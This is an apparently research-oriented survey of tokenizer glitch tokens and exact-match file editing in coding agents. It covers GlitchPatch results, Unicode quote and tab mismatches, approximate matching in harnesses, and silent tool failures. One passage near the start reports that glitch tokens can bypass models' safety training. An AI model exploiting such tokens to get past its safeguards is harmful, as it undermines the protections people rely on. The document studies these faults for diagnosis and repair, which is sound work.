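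*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlitchQuiz, which reuses the three tests with more prompt variants. The paper also reports that glitch tokens can bypass models' safety training, and that the effect carries over to models with other tokenizers. This transfer is a reason to doubt that the token itself is responsible. A string that is one token for one model is usually several for another, so if it disrupts both, its strangeness as text may matter more than how it is tokenized.

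### Tokens that hold part of a character

A token that holds only part of a character does not correspond to any text. The curly quotation marks and the long dash, for example, share their first two bytes, so BPE may merge those bytes into a token that is two-thirds of a character. If the model writes this token and then a letter, the bytes are not valid UTF-8, and most programs display a replacement symbol. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) emphasizes that any model with a byte-level tokenizer can produce such output, because ordinary generation does not force the next token to complete the character.

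One of the short-vector tokens in gpt-oss consists of the bytes 190, 179, 233, 151 and 168. These are the last five of the six bytes in 澳门, the Chinese name for Macau. The token is probably left over from building a token for the whole name, just as `rastructure` is left over from building `Infrastructure`.

A model can learn what a partial token means only from the tokens next to it. In *Improbable bigrams expose vulnerabilities of incomplete tokens in byte-level tokenizers* (2025), Jang, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when those adjacent tokens are unfamiliar. In most source code, this problem occurs only in comments and strings that contain emoji, box-drawing symbols or less common scripts.

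Land and Bartolo found a tokenizer that had no token for byte 241 and replaced the byte with the end-of-text marker. An agent's model could then treat everything after that point as a new document. No current Unicode character uses this byte, so the fault should rarely matter.

### How many tokens are glitch tokens?

For *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues ran the three GlitchQuiz tests on every token of ten models. The model had to repeat the string exactly, list its characters in the right order and give its length. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any test. The rates ranged from 11.86% to 19.50%, which would mean that models handle at least one token in nine abnormally.

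The table also gives the rates for two narrower definitions, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Fails any test (% of vocabulary) | Fails repetition or spelling (%) | Fails repetition (%) | Glitch tokens that fail only the length test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.4 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 18.0 |
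| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.5 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.2 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 23.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 29.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 21.8 |

Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens fail only the length test. Models also miscount the letters of ordinary words, so failing only this test is weak evidence that a token is abnormal. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length test, which suggests the failures are specific to certain tokens. But many tokens are only a few characters long, and their characters are easy to count.

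Repetition is the most relevant test for an agent that has to copy text. The rates on this test are lower, at 6.8% to 9.6%, but still surprisingly high.

Models with the same vocabulary can fail on different tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a vocabulary, but the smaller model failed on 22,026 tokens and the larger on 15,878, so at least 6,148 of the smaller model's glitch tokens were normal for the larger one. Some of these may be ordinary tokens that a weaker model handles badly when the prompt provides no other context.

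Few of the flagged tokens are completely opaque to the model. When Tang and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B twelve further questions about each of its glitch tokens, it got all twelve wrong for only about 0.1% of them. Some of the questions were multiple choice, so the model could sometimes guess correctly. Even so, "glitch token" in this paper covers anything from a string the model has never seen to one it spells slightly wrong.

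### Why deleting a merge backfires

The obvious way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge that creates it. The encoder then stops one step earlier, and the model receives two pieces that are more familiar to it. Tang and colleagues deleted these merges for all the glitch tokens of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. This fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 40.73% in Qwen, but both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before.

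Deleting merges to fix glitch tokens can also break normal ones. Without the merge for `rastructure`, for example, the encoder splits `Infrastructure` into three tokens. Qwen3.8-27B handled this common word well as a single token, but fails at least one of the tests on it after the split. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the merges fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens and broke about 10,300 normal ones.

Deleting earlier merges as well, which breaks tokens into smaller pieces, damaged even more normal tokens and did not reliably fix more glitch tokens. As the pieces got smaller, the share of glitch tokens fixed in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 36.82% to 33.14% and then rose to 37.84%, while in Qwen3.8-27B it rose to 44.23% and then fell to 38.61%.

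### Choosing a replacement for each token

GlitchPatch avoids the damage by leaving the tokenizer unchanged. The encoder runs as usual, then a program looks up each token ID in a table and replaces only those of known glitch tokens. `Infrastructure` can still be built because `rastructure` remains available as an intermediate step. The replacement always decodes to the same bytes, so the text does not change.

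The main task is finding the best replacement for each token. GlitchPatch treats the positions between a token's bytes as points on a line, and every normal token that covers a stretch of those bytes as a link between two points. Each route from start to finish is a possible replacement. For example, `rastructure` could become `ra` and `structure` if both are normal tokens. The search includes routes that BPE would never take. When Tang and colleagues instead allowed only pieces from the token's own merge history, the share of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens that they fixed fell from 87.50% to 73.82%.

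A long token can have more than 50 routes, too many to test in full. GlitchPatch first ranks them by how often the model fails on each piece, and on each pair of neighbouring pieces, in a few short questions. It tests the best eight properly. Each has to pass one repetition, one spelling and one length question, and then receives a score from twelve more:

U = F/12 − 2R/m − 0.02·A/8

F is the number of questions the model gets right only with the replacement, R is the number it gets wrong only with the replacement, m is the number it got right with the original token, and A is the number of added tokens, which can be at most eight. Suppose the model answered six questions correctly with the original token. A replacement that adds two tokens, corrects five of the six wrong answers and makes one right answer wrong scores 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. If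 it made two right answers wrong, the score would be negative. The replacement with the highest score must also pass four new questions before it is added to the table.

On average, GlitchPatch fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens in the ten models, reducing the share of the vocabulary that failed a test from 14.88% to 2.27%. The final tests were worded differently from the questions used in the search, so the replacements did not just fit particular prompts. Since the characters stayed the same, these fixes are good evidence that the original tokens were part of the problem.

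Long tokens hiding their letters cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Tang and colleagues made every character visible by replacing each of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens with single characters or bytes, the model passed all three tests for only 51% of them. Single characters may be awkward for a model that rarely reads them in a row, and some of the strings are probably just hard. Some of the flagged tokens may also be borderline cases, for which a search through eight alternatives has a good chance of finding one that passes.

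About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no replacement, because they are single bytes or other short pieces that no combination of normal tokens can produce. The replacement table is also specific to one version of one model, and rebuilding it took 0.36 to 2.08 hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

### Repairs inside the model

Three earlier methods change the model instead of its input. GlitchProber monitors the model's activity while it runs and moves abnormal values back towards the range typical of normal tokens. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* introduces GlitchEdit, which changes the glitch token's vector by mixing it with the vectors of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component that switches on when a glitch token appears.

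Tang and colleagues compared all four on the same tokens.

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed (%) | Normal tokens broken, ten models | Extra response time (%) | Preparation (hours) | Code identifiers handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 52.6 |
| GlitchProber | 24.63 | 382 | about 9.2 | 2.19 | 54.0 |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39 | 182 | 0 | 4.28 | 57.3 |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73 | 713 | about 1.0 | 10.41 | 61.3 |
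| GlitchPatch | 85.10 | 0 | under 0.1 | 0.89 | 68.3 |

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because, by design, a normal token on its own never triggers a replacement. This advantage is smaller than it looks, since even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in 2,000 of the roughly 1.58 million normal tokens across the ten models.

GlitchProber does much worse here than in its own paper, where Zhang, Meng and colleagues reported an average repair rate of 50.06% on five older models. They defined glitch tokens using only the repetition test, and Tang and colleagues measured 22.9% under the same definition, so the definition does not explain the difference. The method may transfer poorly to newer models, or it may have needed more tuning than a rival team gave it.

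GlitchPatch is practical for companies that run models because engineers can add or remove it without changing a model they have already tested. It repairs only the model's input, so it does nothing about a glitch token the model generates until that text comes back as input.

### Glitch tokens in code

The last column of the table comes from a test in which a glitch token's string served as the name of a variable or function. Given the beginning of a function, the model had to complete it using the name correctly. On 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens for each of five models, average accuracy was 52.6% with the original tokens and 68.3% with GlitchPatch. In a related test, models had to copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens that contained a glitch token. They copied 39.5% of the sentences exactly before the repair and 65.7% after it.

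Many editing tools require an agent to do something close to copying a sentence, so failing six times out of ten would be serious if glitch tokens were common. But Tang and colleagues chose glitch tokens at random from the vocabulary, so obscure strings count as much as ones that appear in real files. They also do not report how often the models succeed with normal tokens of similar length, so some of the remaining errors may not be caused by glitch tokens.

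Results on ordinary programming tasks are more reassuring. The ten models each attempted the 164 Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, and 124 of the 1,640 prompts (7.6%) contained at least one of the model's glitch tokens. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 101 of those prompts, which did not change whether any solution was correct.

Glitch tokens therefore do appear in everyday code, but it seems that either these are mild cases or the tasks do not depend on them. HumanEval tasks are short and use conventional names. A large repository with generated identifiers, encoded data and unusual package names would be a harder test, which Tang and colleagues did not run.

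### A prompt that Claude Opus 5 continued

Tang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 among the current models that still have glitch tokens. They cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), a post about a message containing only the words "see the below" and, on a later line, a long dash. The model often replied with long, unrelated texts that looked like other people's prompts. When asked where a text had come from, it attributed the text to the user.

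Hruss attributes the behavior not to a particular token but to the model treating the message as an unfinished prompt and continuing it, as a model would before instruction tuning. The results of changing the words support this explanation. "See the math proof below" produced a proof and "see the story below" produced a story, so the model understood the words and supplied the text they described. Other users had mixed success reproducing the effect. One saw it about 70% of the time, while another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the API.

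*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, July 2026) measured a closely related behaviour in about 1,370 calls. When sent only `---` or `##`, the model often wrote a whole essay or short story. In Markdown, a notation for formatting documents, `---` draws a line and `##` begins a heading. When sent `--`, which has no such meaning, the model pointed out that the message seemed empty.

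The most revealing input looked like the top of a blog post's source file and ended with the line `layout: post`. In one reply, the model continued directly from the user's last character, starting with `_id:` and so turning `post` into the name `post_id:`. It did not do this with ordinary prose. Given "The quick brown fo", it replied in all 12 attempts that the text seemed cut off.

Adding context also stopped the behaviour. Without a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation), `---` produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. It produced none in 24 attempts with a system prompt stating that the model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface.

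These results do not fit a glitch token. Three dashes and a pair of hash signs are very common in training text, and the model had evidently learned what they mean here. More likely, it failed to track where the user's message ended. Tokenization could still play some part, since `--` and `---` may well be different tokens. Testing that would require sending the same dashes in a different tokenization, which nobody outside Anthropic can do when the interface accepts only text.

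### Lottery spam in agent logs

Reports from agents in real use involve more likely candidates for glitch tokens, but these appear in the model's output. In early 2026, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported on OpenAI's developer forum that Codex had begun to put Chinese gambling phrases into its messages and code (*Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*). In at least one case, Codex had written them to a file and then had to revert the change.

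Another user in the thread posted a log from GPT-5.3-Codex, dated 20 February 2026. The model had finished a message in Japanese about a testing plan and then tried to run a command that prints the date, but it wrote an Armenian word and a Chinese phrase about winning the lottery every day between the tool's name and the command. The harness treated all of this text as part of the message to the user and marked the task as complete. The log shows no sign that the command ran.

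Developers using other models described the same pattern. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, GPT-5.4 wrote similar phrases instead of calling a tool to update insurance details. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, GPT-5.2 went on to repeat the tool's name until the developer restarted the server. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes gambling phrases at the end of otherwise normal reports from scheduled tasks.

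The phrases closely resemble junk tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary. Both the forum logs and the list of gpt-oss tokens with long vectors contain variations on 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") and the Thai words for an oath of allegiance. So the models were probably outputting single, badly learned tokens rather than spelling out advertisements character by character. In the forum thread, OpenAI staff asked for examples, but nobody established a cause.

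These tokens may be a symptom of the failed tool calls rather than their cause. In the logs, they appear where the model should have written a control marker or the start of the tool's input. If something prevents the model from writing the right token there, the model must write another, and a token that training has hardly touched may have kept a higher score than it should. In one case, the phrases stopped after the developer removed two settings, one of which limited tool calls to zero. The developer thought this might be a coincidence, but a limit of zero could plausibly block the marker that begins a call.

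OpenAI had found a comparable fault before. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that GPT-5-Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence because of a bug in constrained decoding. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The fault was in the software around the model, although users saw it as strange text from the model.

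None of these reports shows an agent damaging a file because it misread a glitch token, and there seems to be no published example elsewhere. Such a case would be hard to recognize, because a developer who found a wrong package name in an edit would have to check how the tokenizer encodes the correct name and then test whether the model can repeat it.

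## File edits that must match character for character

An exact-match edit succeeds only if the model reproduces the old text exactly, so it tests how well the model copies. These failures are easy to count because a mismatch produces an error. Their cause is harder to determine, because the error message is the same whether the model misread a token, the file display was misleading, or the file changed after the model read it.

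### The exact-match edit, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for its text editor tool includes an example in which a Python loop, `for num in range(2, limit + 1)`, lacks its final colon. The edit works like this:

1. The model asks to view the file, and the harness returns the text with a number in front of each line.
2. The model sends the file's path, the old text and the new text, which here is the same line with a colon.
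3. The harness counts how often the old text occurs in the file.
4. If the count is one, the harness makes the replacement. Otherwise it changes nothing and returns an error.

The old text "must match exactly, including whitespace and indentation". The harness uses an ordinary string search, which doesn't accept near matches. Two tabs and eight spaces may look identical on a screen, but a tab is byte 9 and a space is byte 32. If the model gets one character wrong in a 40-line passage, the search finds no match and the whole edit fails.

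The model also can't always copy text by repeating the tokens it has read. In Anthropic's example, the line with the loop appears as `19:` followed by five spaces, but only four of them are in the file. The GPT-4 pattern would split the displayed line into a piece of four spaces and `␣for`, but the line in the edit into a piece of three spaces and `␣for`. Indentation is so common in code that large models have presumably learned to make this adjustment.

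### What other edit formats require

Rewriting the whole file requires the most copying, because the model has to reproduce even the lines that should stay the same. The harness has no old text to check them against, so a wrong character anywhere goes straight into the file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose file-writing tool won't overwrite existing files because agents often reconstruct them from memory.

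A patch in the common unified diff format contains the lines to delete, the lines to add and unchanged lines around them. The program that applies the patch uses the deleted and unchanged lines to find where the change goes, so the model has to copy both. Each line also begins with an extra character (a minus sign, a plus sign or a space), which changes the indentation tokens much as line numbers do.

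A line-numbered edit, such as an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52, does not require copying the old text. But the line numbers must be correct, and they become wrong as soon as someone adds a line above them.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured what happens when a file changes after the model reads it but before the model's edit is applied. The study took 640 edits to 224 Python files and changed the files' indentation, or inserted and deleted lines, before applying the edits.

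| Format | Old text the model must copy | Applied correctly after the change (%) | Applied wrongly without an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and replace, exact | The passage to change | 17.6 | 0 |
| Search and replace, whitespace normalized | The same, apart from whitespace | 57.1 | 0 |
| Search and replace, approximate | Roughly the same text | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Unified diff | The deleted lines and their neighbours | 37.5 to 53.6 | 0 |
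| Line numbers | None | 0 | 99.1 |

Line-numbered edits don't require the agent to copy existing text, but they also lose the check that copying provides. When an exact-match edit fails, the agent has to try again, whereas a line-numbered edit in the wrong place damages the file and still reports success. Althoubi also tested edits that replace a whole function by name. These replaced the wrong function in 12.7% of cases, even in unchanged files, because several functions had the same name.

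The edits in this study came from a program, not a model. The results therefore show how well each format works when its information is outdated, but not how often models miscopy a passage.

Models also write some formats better than others. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell significantly with unified-diff-style patches, and suggests that the unchanged lines confuse the model. *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a benchmark of these formats, also reports better results for search and replace, although one model it tested scored zero with that format. The best format probably depends on which formats a model was trained on. According to Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization*, GPT-5 does best with a format that resembles a unified diff, while Claude models prefer string replacement.

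### Failed edits by cause

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) examined 4,000 attempts to fix real software bugs by four models in two harnesses. It distinguishes three ways a string replacement can fail: the old text is not in the file, it occurs more than once, or it is identical to the new text. Missing old text was particularly common in attempts that never fixed the bug, and weaker models had more failed edits than Claude Sonnet 4. In one attempt, Mistral's Devstral model tried and failed to edit the same file 183 times before reaching the cost limit.

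The study attributes failures to find the old text to formatting and other small differences, but it does not trace their source. OpenDev's developers examined their own failure logs more closely. Their first edit tool tried an exact match, then a match that ignored surrounding whitespace, and it was the largest source of "content not found" errors. The remaining mismatches involved indentation, other whitespace, backslash escapes and passages that the model had quoted only in part. Some arose because the model rebuilt the code from memory instead of copying it.

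The harness can make such reconstruction necessary. OpenDev shortens lines longer than 2,000 characters and removes the middle of files longer than 30,000, so the model cannot copy the missing text, whatever tokenizer it uses.

A search-and-replace edit can also fail because the old text occurs more than once in the file, even if the model copied it perfectly. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) generated 97 edits by program, which ruled out copying errors, but 11 still failed in search-and-replace form because the old text was not unique. Unified diffs avoided this problem but used 42% more tokens than the paper's own format, while search and replace used about as many as the paper's format.

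In *AgentLens* (2026), 11 of 32 reviews of coding sessions describe unstable editing. The usual causes were speculative changes, outdated copies of the text to be replaced, and missing dependencies. None of these studies counts misread characters separately. Failed edits are also not the main reason strong models fail tasks. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) tested five variants of GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3-235B, and in 64% to 69% of their failures the agent had edited the right functions but written the wrong fix.

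### The editor that deleted spaces

According to Sweep's post, about 13% of its coding agent's string replacements failed in real use, compared with under 1% of file reads and searches. In 77% of the failed replacements, or about 10% of all replacements, the text to be replaced was not in the file. Sweep sells the agent and does not report how many edits it counted.

Many of these failures came from deleted whitespace. Claude models tend to put spaces on the blank lines between pieces of code. Sweep's agent works inside JetBrains code editors, which by default delete trailing whitespace when they save a file. The model's context did not include this change, so when the model next edited the same code, it quoted its earlier text with the spaces, and the harness found no match.

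Sweep changed its harness to remove the spaces from blank lines before inserting the model's code. The harness also edits the conversation history, so the model later reads the version without those spaces. The failure rate fell from 13% to 8%. If the whole improvement came from edits whose old text was missing from the file, the invisible spaces had caused about half of those failures. Sweep compared the rates before and after the change rather than running both versions at once, so something else may have contributed.

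The figures provide little evidence about tokenization. In the failures that Sweep fixed, the model had reproduced its own text exactly, including invisible characters, but the file had changed. A model that read single bytes would have made the same unsuccessful edit.

Sweep decided against telling the model not to write trailing whitespace, partly because it believes such instructions make the code worse. Its evidence is one pair of responses in which the instructed model wrote "=" instead of "≈" in a comment, which could easily be chance.

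### Tabs and spaces

Tabs cause a mismatch that looks more like a reading error. In *Claude Code's Edit Tool Has a Tabs Problem*, a developer describes watching Claude Code fail at the same edit four times. A line in the file began with two tabs, but the model wrote eight spaces.

The developer attributes the failures to tabs reaching the model as spaces when it reads a file. If the harness does convert them, the model's input doesn't show which characters the file contains, and a different tokenizer would not help. But the post doesn't show the text that the harness sent, so the developer may be guessing about the conversion based on the failures.

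A model might also read tabs correctly but still write spaces, if most similar code in its training data used spaces. The problem disappeared in later sessions after Claude Code saved a note that the project uses tabs, which fits this explanation because it shows that the model could write tabs when told they were needed. However, the note would have helped just as much if the harness had hidden the tabs, so the fix does not show whether the harness or the model's habit was responsible.

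Tokenization is a poor explanation for why agents confuse tabs with spaces. A tokenizer that preserves whitespace gives tabs and spaces different token IDs, and both are very common in code.

Tokenization better explains the wrong number of tabs, which the developer also encountered in code with seven or eight levels of indentation. The GPT-4 pattern groups all the tabs before a word except the last into one piece, so the model may need to have learned how many tabs a single token contains. The display can make this harder. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes a view in which a tab separates the line number from the text, so a line that begins with seven tabs appears with eight, and the model has to leave one out.

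Comparing the file with the text sent to the model would show whether the harness had converted the tabs. If the harness had not, asking the model to name the characters at the start of the line would help show whether it misread the tabs or tends to write spaces anyway.

### Curly and straight quotation marks

In January 2025, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not work with files containing curly quotation marks. The post, *Inability to work with files with smart/curly quotes/apostrophes*, gives this example from a JavaScript file:

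| | Line of code |
|---|---|
| Before | `const text = 'We can’t do this'` |
| After | `const text = 'We can't do this'` |

The straight apostrophe ends the string after `We can`, and the rest of the line causes a syntax error. This failure is easy to notice, but in a double-quoted string or a comment, the same substitution changes the text without breaking the program.

In *Unicode apostrophes get replaced with ASCII apostophes in all edits*, another Cursor user posted the bytes before and after an edit. The curly apostrophe (226, 128, 153) had become a straight one (39). The agent made hundreds of these changes in parts of the file that the user had not asked it to edit, and the user had to reject them one by one.

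Tokenization does not explain the error well, even if the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into several tokens. In the January report, the model could tell straight and curly marks apart and describe them, but it then wrote a straight one as the example of each. A model that misread the character would not have been able to describe the difference. OpenAI's models also read subword tokens, and ChatGPT returned curly quotes to a user in the same thread. Claude's tokenizer isn't public, so a fault specific to it remains possible.

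The first user saw the same behaviour on Anthropic's own website, so Cursor was not the source either, or at least not the only one. Software at Anthropic could in principle replace the characters after the model writes them, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it did.

The most likely explanation is that the model learned to favor straight quotation marks. Programming languages use them, and if Anthropic also straightened the quotes in the answers it used for training, the model would have learned to read curly quotes but never to write them. This matches what users describe, but it is still a guess.

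Anthropic has apparently acknowledged the problem but not explained it. The documentation of *smartquote*, a package that restores curly quotes in model output, cites a GitHub comment in which Anthropic confirmed that it would not fix the problem soon.

Later models still had this problem. In *Cursor created duplicate directories with different Unicode apostrophe, causing silent write failures*, Cursor's staff confirmed that Claude Opus 4.5 straightens curly apostrophes in its tool calls, which can also alter file paths. Complaints continued after the release of Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

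Recent Claude models seem to copy ordinary code accurately. *Better Models*, a blog post from July 2026, examines edits by Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 that a harness called Pi rejected. In the calls the author inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, and Pi rejected the edits only because the model had added invented fields to the request.

Some damaged characters come from the harness instead. In *StrReplace Tool Corrupting UTF-8 Characters*, a thread about a version of Cursor from May 2026, staff confirmed a bug where the tool does not always preserve a file's encoding, which can corrupt Chinese characters and other non-ASCII text. A developer who saw only the damaged file could easily blame the tokenizer.

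### Accepting quotation marks that differ

An exact-match tool would have prevented some of this damage. If the file contains `can’t` and the model quotes it as `can't`, the search finds nothing and the file doesn't change. But the model may then repeat the edit many times, so several harnesses treat the two apostrophes as equal when they search for the old text. The edit then succeeds and writes the new text, with its straight apostrophe, to the file.

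This happened in Roo Code, another coding agent. roomote-agent (2025) proposed a fix and blamed the harness, which treated curly and straight quotes as equal for the search but did not restore the curly ones afterwards. The model was also part of the cause, because it wrote the straight quotes in the new text.

The proposed fix would have changed straight marks in the new text back to the curly ones found in the old. A review comment pointed out that it used a single curly form for every matching straight mark. In the JavaScript line above, it would probably have curled the two marks that enclose the string as well as the apostrophe, breaking the code in a new way. A maintainer closed the proposal because it treated the symptom rather than the cause.

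Claude Code works similarly, according to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*. It tries an exact match first, then one that ignores the difference between curly and straight quotes, and gives the new text the quote style of the passage it replaces. It carries the same risk as Roo Code when a passage contains both styles, because the software has to guess which marks belong to the program and which to the prose.

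According to the post, this step is there because the model writes curly quotes where the file has straight ones. Cursor's users saw the opposite, but ignoring the difference between quote styles helps the search succeed in both cases.

### Approximate matching

Other harnesses accept many more differences. OpenDev now tries nine kinds of match, from exact to very loose, and its developers report, without giving figures, that this resolved the vast majority of edit failures. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI tries four kinds of match and then uses a language model to correct the old and new text. That model also works with tokens, and its correction may match the wrong passage.

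The file *edit.go*, from a version of the coding agent Crush, shows in detail how such matching works and how it can go wrong. If the exact text is missing, the program ignores trailing spaces, then extra blank lines, and finally all indentation. It applies most of these corrections only to the old text and inserts the new text as the model wrote it. Several errors follow from this:

- If the file uses tabs and the model writes spaces, a match that ignores indentation succeeds, and the spaces go into the file. In a Makefile, where commands normally have to begin with a tab, this breaks the build.
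- If the model copies line numbers from the file view into both texts, the program removes them from the old text only, and the numbers end up in the file.
- If the model replaces a complete code block in a Markdown document, the program removes the lines that open and close the block from the old text but not from the new. The document then contains them twice.
- The program deletes invisible characters from the old text even when the file contains them. Some emoji need such a character to join their parts, so a model that copies one of them correctly gets an error.

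Only the last of these is a clean failure. In the other three, the tool reports success.

Althoubi's results show that the rules for accepting a match strongly affect how often edits go wrong. Approximate matching misplaced 2.3% of single edits but 39% of edits that changed several passages together, because there was less text to match in each passage. Even with exact matching, accepting the first of several matches led to errors in 2.0% of cases.

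Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, requires a minimum amount of old text and rejects ambiguous matches. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it rejects some correct edits.

### Formatters and outdated files

An automatic formatter can repair some of the damage after an edit, for example by converting spaces back to tabs. But it can also cause another failure by changing the file after the model has read or written it, as the JetBrains editors did. Trailing whitespace can also be meaningful, since two spaces at the end of a line create a line break in Markdown, and trailing spaces in a multi-line string are part of the program's data.

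Harnesses check whether a file has changed since the model read it. Claude Code checks the file's modification time before it asks the user for permission, and again just before it writes the file. Some antivirus and cloud storage programs update that time without changing the text, so Claude Code also compares the contents if the model has read the whole file. It refuses to edit a file that the model has read only in part. OpenDev makes a similar check and tells the model to read the file again if it has changed.

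Such a check would also stop most of the line-numbered edits that Althoubi found dangerous, because a file with an extra line no longer matches the version the model read. The model then has to use tokens to reread the file, but it can copy the current text.

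## Tool calls, file paths and shell commands

An exact-match edit compares the model's text with the file before changing anything. Most other tools have nothing to compare it with. A program that creates files accepts any legal name, and a shell runs any command it can parse, so a wrong character may cause an error in one command and go unnoticed in another.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure returns an error message that the agent can act on. In a silent failure, the tool reports success or returns nothing, although the result is wrong. Suppose a folder contains `config.yaml` and the model misspells the name as `confg.yaml`. A command that reads from the misspelled path fails loudly, but one that writes to it creates a second file, and the program continues to use the old settings.

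In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice two kinds of tool fault. Six models worked on 24 tasks with simulated tools, such as a file system and a travel booking service. Kraishan introduced one fault per run. In some runs, the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

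The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without a fault, so some of the 58.8% are probably false alarms. Reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

A misspelled path may be even harder to notice. In Kraishan's wrong-value runs, the returned value was wrong although the simulated system was in the correct state. When an agent writes to the wrong path, the returned message is true because the tool did write a file, but the file is in the wrong place.

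Agents often discover such mistakes late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed terminal runs by agents using models from 2025. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7, but half showed no sign of it until around step 16. By then, most had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The decisive errors were mostly wrong beliefs about the task or the system.

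### The folder with a curly apostrophe

A user of the code editor Cursor reported a silent failure caused by one character. The project was on a Mac, in a folder with a curly apostrophe in its name, like `Person’s Directory`. When the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, wrote or edited a file, the tool reported success, but the file went into a new folder with a straight apostrophe, `Person's Directory`. The agent's read tool still returned the old version from the original folder, so the edits seemed to disappear. The two folders diverged further as work continued.

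Cursor's staff confirmed in *Cursor created duplicate directories with different Unicode apostrophe, causing silent write failures* that the path in the model's tool call already contains the straight apostrophe. They also confirmed that the Mac's file system treats the two apostrophes as different characters. The write tool evidently creates missing folders, since the call would otherwise have failed with an error. In *Agent terminal commands fail when workspace path contains apostrophe*, staff described the same fault on Windows. They later found it again in version 3.23.13 and said nobody was actively working on it.

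Nobody has established why the path contains a straight apostrophe. The model may have learned to prefer straight marks, as it seems to have done for quotation marks inside files. Tokenization or software at Anthropic could also be responsible, and Cursor's staff cannot observe either. Neither thread explains why reads still reached the original folder. If the model straightened every path, a read should have failed or returned the file from the new folder. The read tool may tolerate the difference, or the model may have used a shorter path that left out the folder's name.

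*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, argues that a silent failure is a failure of the whole chain from agent to tool. The Cursor case fits this description well. The model's call had the wrong character, the tool created an unrequested folder, and the success message did not mention the folder. A write tool that refused to create folders without an explicit request would have made the failure visible, whatever caused the straight apostrophe.

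A straight apostrophe in a folder name caused a different fault in Cursor. On Windows, every command the agent ran in such a folder failed with a parsing error, even `python --version`. The error came from Cursor, not the model, because Cursor puts the agent's commands inside a PowerShell script that escaped the apostrophe incorrectly. Users can work around both faults by creating a link to the folder under a name without an apostrophe and opening the project through that link.

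People also confuse these characters. A Microsoft (2009) blog post describes someone who typed curly quotation marks around the file name `aaa bbb.txt` on a command line. The command did not treat them as quotation marks, so it split the name at the space and reported that it could not find either part.

### One string through three layers

A model writes a tool call as text, with special markers that show where the call begins and ends. The call may contain a shell command that itself contains a program, and each layer has its own special characters. A backslash before a character usually removes or adds a special meaning, and writing these backslashes is called escaping.

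Suppose an agent has to run a Python program that prints `"C:\new"`, with the quotation marks, followed by a line break.

| Layer | Text | Backslashes |
|---|---|---|
| The string itself | `"C:\new"⏎` | 1 |
| Python source code | `"\"C:\\new\"\n"` | 5 |
| Shell command | `python3 -c 'print("\"C:\\new\"\n")'` | 5 |
| JSON tool call | `"python3 -c 'print(\"\\\"C:\\\\new\\\"\\n\")'"` | 14 |

In Python, a quotation mark ends the string, so each quotation mark inside the string needs a backslash before it. The backslash in the path also needs one, and `\n` stands for the line break. The shell command adds no backslashes, because a Unix shell leaves everything between single quotation marks unchanged. JSON then requires a backslash before every double quotation mark and every backslash in the command. If the shell command had used double quotation marks, the JSON version would need 34 backslashes.

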